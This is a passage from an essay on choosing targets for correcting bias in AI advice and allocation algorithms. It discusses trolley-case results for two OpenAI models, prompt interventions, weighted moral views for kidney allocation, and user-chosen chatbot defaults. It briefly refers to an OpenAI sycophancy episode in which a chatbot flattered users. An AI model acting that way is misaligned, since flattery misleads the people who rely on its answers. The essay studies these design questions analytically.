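A developer who wants to correct the preference also has to choose a target. She could aim for the level of omission bias that people have, which treats the human preference as a value and only the excess as an error, or for none, which treats the human preference as an error too. Existing models give conflicting advice. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked two OpenAI models for advice on the trolley cases 1,000 times each. GPT-4o recommended hitting the switch 41.5% of the time and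 never recommended pushing the man. o1-mini recommended hitting the switch 99.2% of the time and pushing the man 40.1% of the time. o1-mini will seem less biased to somebody who thinks that only the number of deaths matters, but dangerous to somebody who thinks people have a right not to be pushed off bridges.

Lee and colleagues tried to reduce omission bias by changing the instructions. Asking a model to think step by step, or to state a moral principle before answering, made it recommend inaction both times less often, on average. Asking it to argue against its first answer, or to imagine the reversed situation, had the opposite effect. The first two instructions also made the models recommend acting both times more often, so Lee and colleagues don't claim to have simply removed a bias. Someone who thought the driver was right to leave the deer to his friend would say these instructions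 made some of the advice worse.

### Weighing several assumptions or letting people choose

A designer could have the system give some weight to each of several views about what counts as an error and act on the combined result. This seems more modest than relying entirely on one disputed view, and it would often be more sensible, but someone still has to choose the weights, and that choice requires normative assumptions.

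Suppose the algorithm has to break a tie for a kidney between a 30-year-old heavy drinker and a 70-year-old who rarely drank. On the age view, only age should count, and passing over drinkers is prejudice against people with an illness. On the drinking view, only drinking should count, and passing over old people is prejudice. Suppose also that giving the kidney to the younger patient is 6 points better than the alternative on the age view and 7 points worse on the drinking view. The algorithm multiplies each number by that view's weight.

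| Weight on age view | Weight on drinking view | Points for the younger patient | Points for the older patient | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3.0 | 3.5 | The older patient |
| 60% | 40% | 3.6 | 2.8 | The younger patient |
| 50%, with its points doubled | 50% | 6.0 | 3.5 | The younger patient |

Moving a tenth of the weight from one view to the other changes who gets the transplant. Changing the scale also changes the recipient, as the last row shows. The two views have no common unit, so someone has to decide how much a point on one is worth on the other. The choice of recipient now depends on the weights and the scale instead of on a single assumption about errors.

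Collecting more choices from the public wouldn't determine the weights. About 60% of respondents would probably choose the younger patient here, but an advocate of the drinking view will say that this majority reflects the prejudice that needs correcting. The designer could instead ask people which view they hold and weight each view by its share of supporters, but that assumes everyone's opinion about bias counts equally and needs no correction. She could also skip the points and follow whichever view has the most weight, but that rule ignores how much is at stake under the other view, and choosing it is another normative decision.

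Letting people choose works better for chatbots than for kidney allocation, where each patient would choose the view that favors him. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI observed that a single default can't capture every preference when 500 million people use ChatGPT every week. The man whose dog died could choose a setting for comfort, and the woman with the budget could choose one for candor. This would respect their differences without anyone deciding which of them is mistaken.

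But somebody has to write the menu and set the default. Suppose that out of 100 users, 15 choose candor, 10 choose comfort and 75 never open the settings. Then 90 users get candid answers if candor is the default, and 15 do if comfort is. The evidence on pension plans suggests that many people would keep the default. The designer also needs a rule for people who change their minds. If the man chose candor in January and his dog dies in March, the system can follow the setting or give him the comfort he seems to want now. Following the setting means treating his wish in March as a lapse, and comforting him means treating the setting as out of date.

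Stating the weights and rules openly is still very useful because people can then work out where they matter. In the 28 pairs of patients that Freedman and colleagues used, the age view and the drinking view lead to opposite choices in only four, where a younger heavy drinker competes with an older person who rarely drank. In another 20, either both views lead to the same choice or only one leads to a choice, so any mixture of the two gives the same answer. In the last four, the patients differ only in whether they have had cancer, which is irrelevant to both views. People who disagree about the weights therefore need to argue about only the first four pairs. Similarly, Freedman and colleagues found in simulations that changing the sizes of the scores hardly affected who got a kidney as long as the order of the patients stayed the same, and that the scores mainly affected patient-donor pairs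 whose blood types made them hard to match.

Publishing a rule also lets outsiders object to it. Because OpenAI had published its standard, Adler could say that the company had broken it. A user who wants more comfort and less candor can use the same document to argue that the standard itself is wrong.
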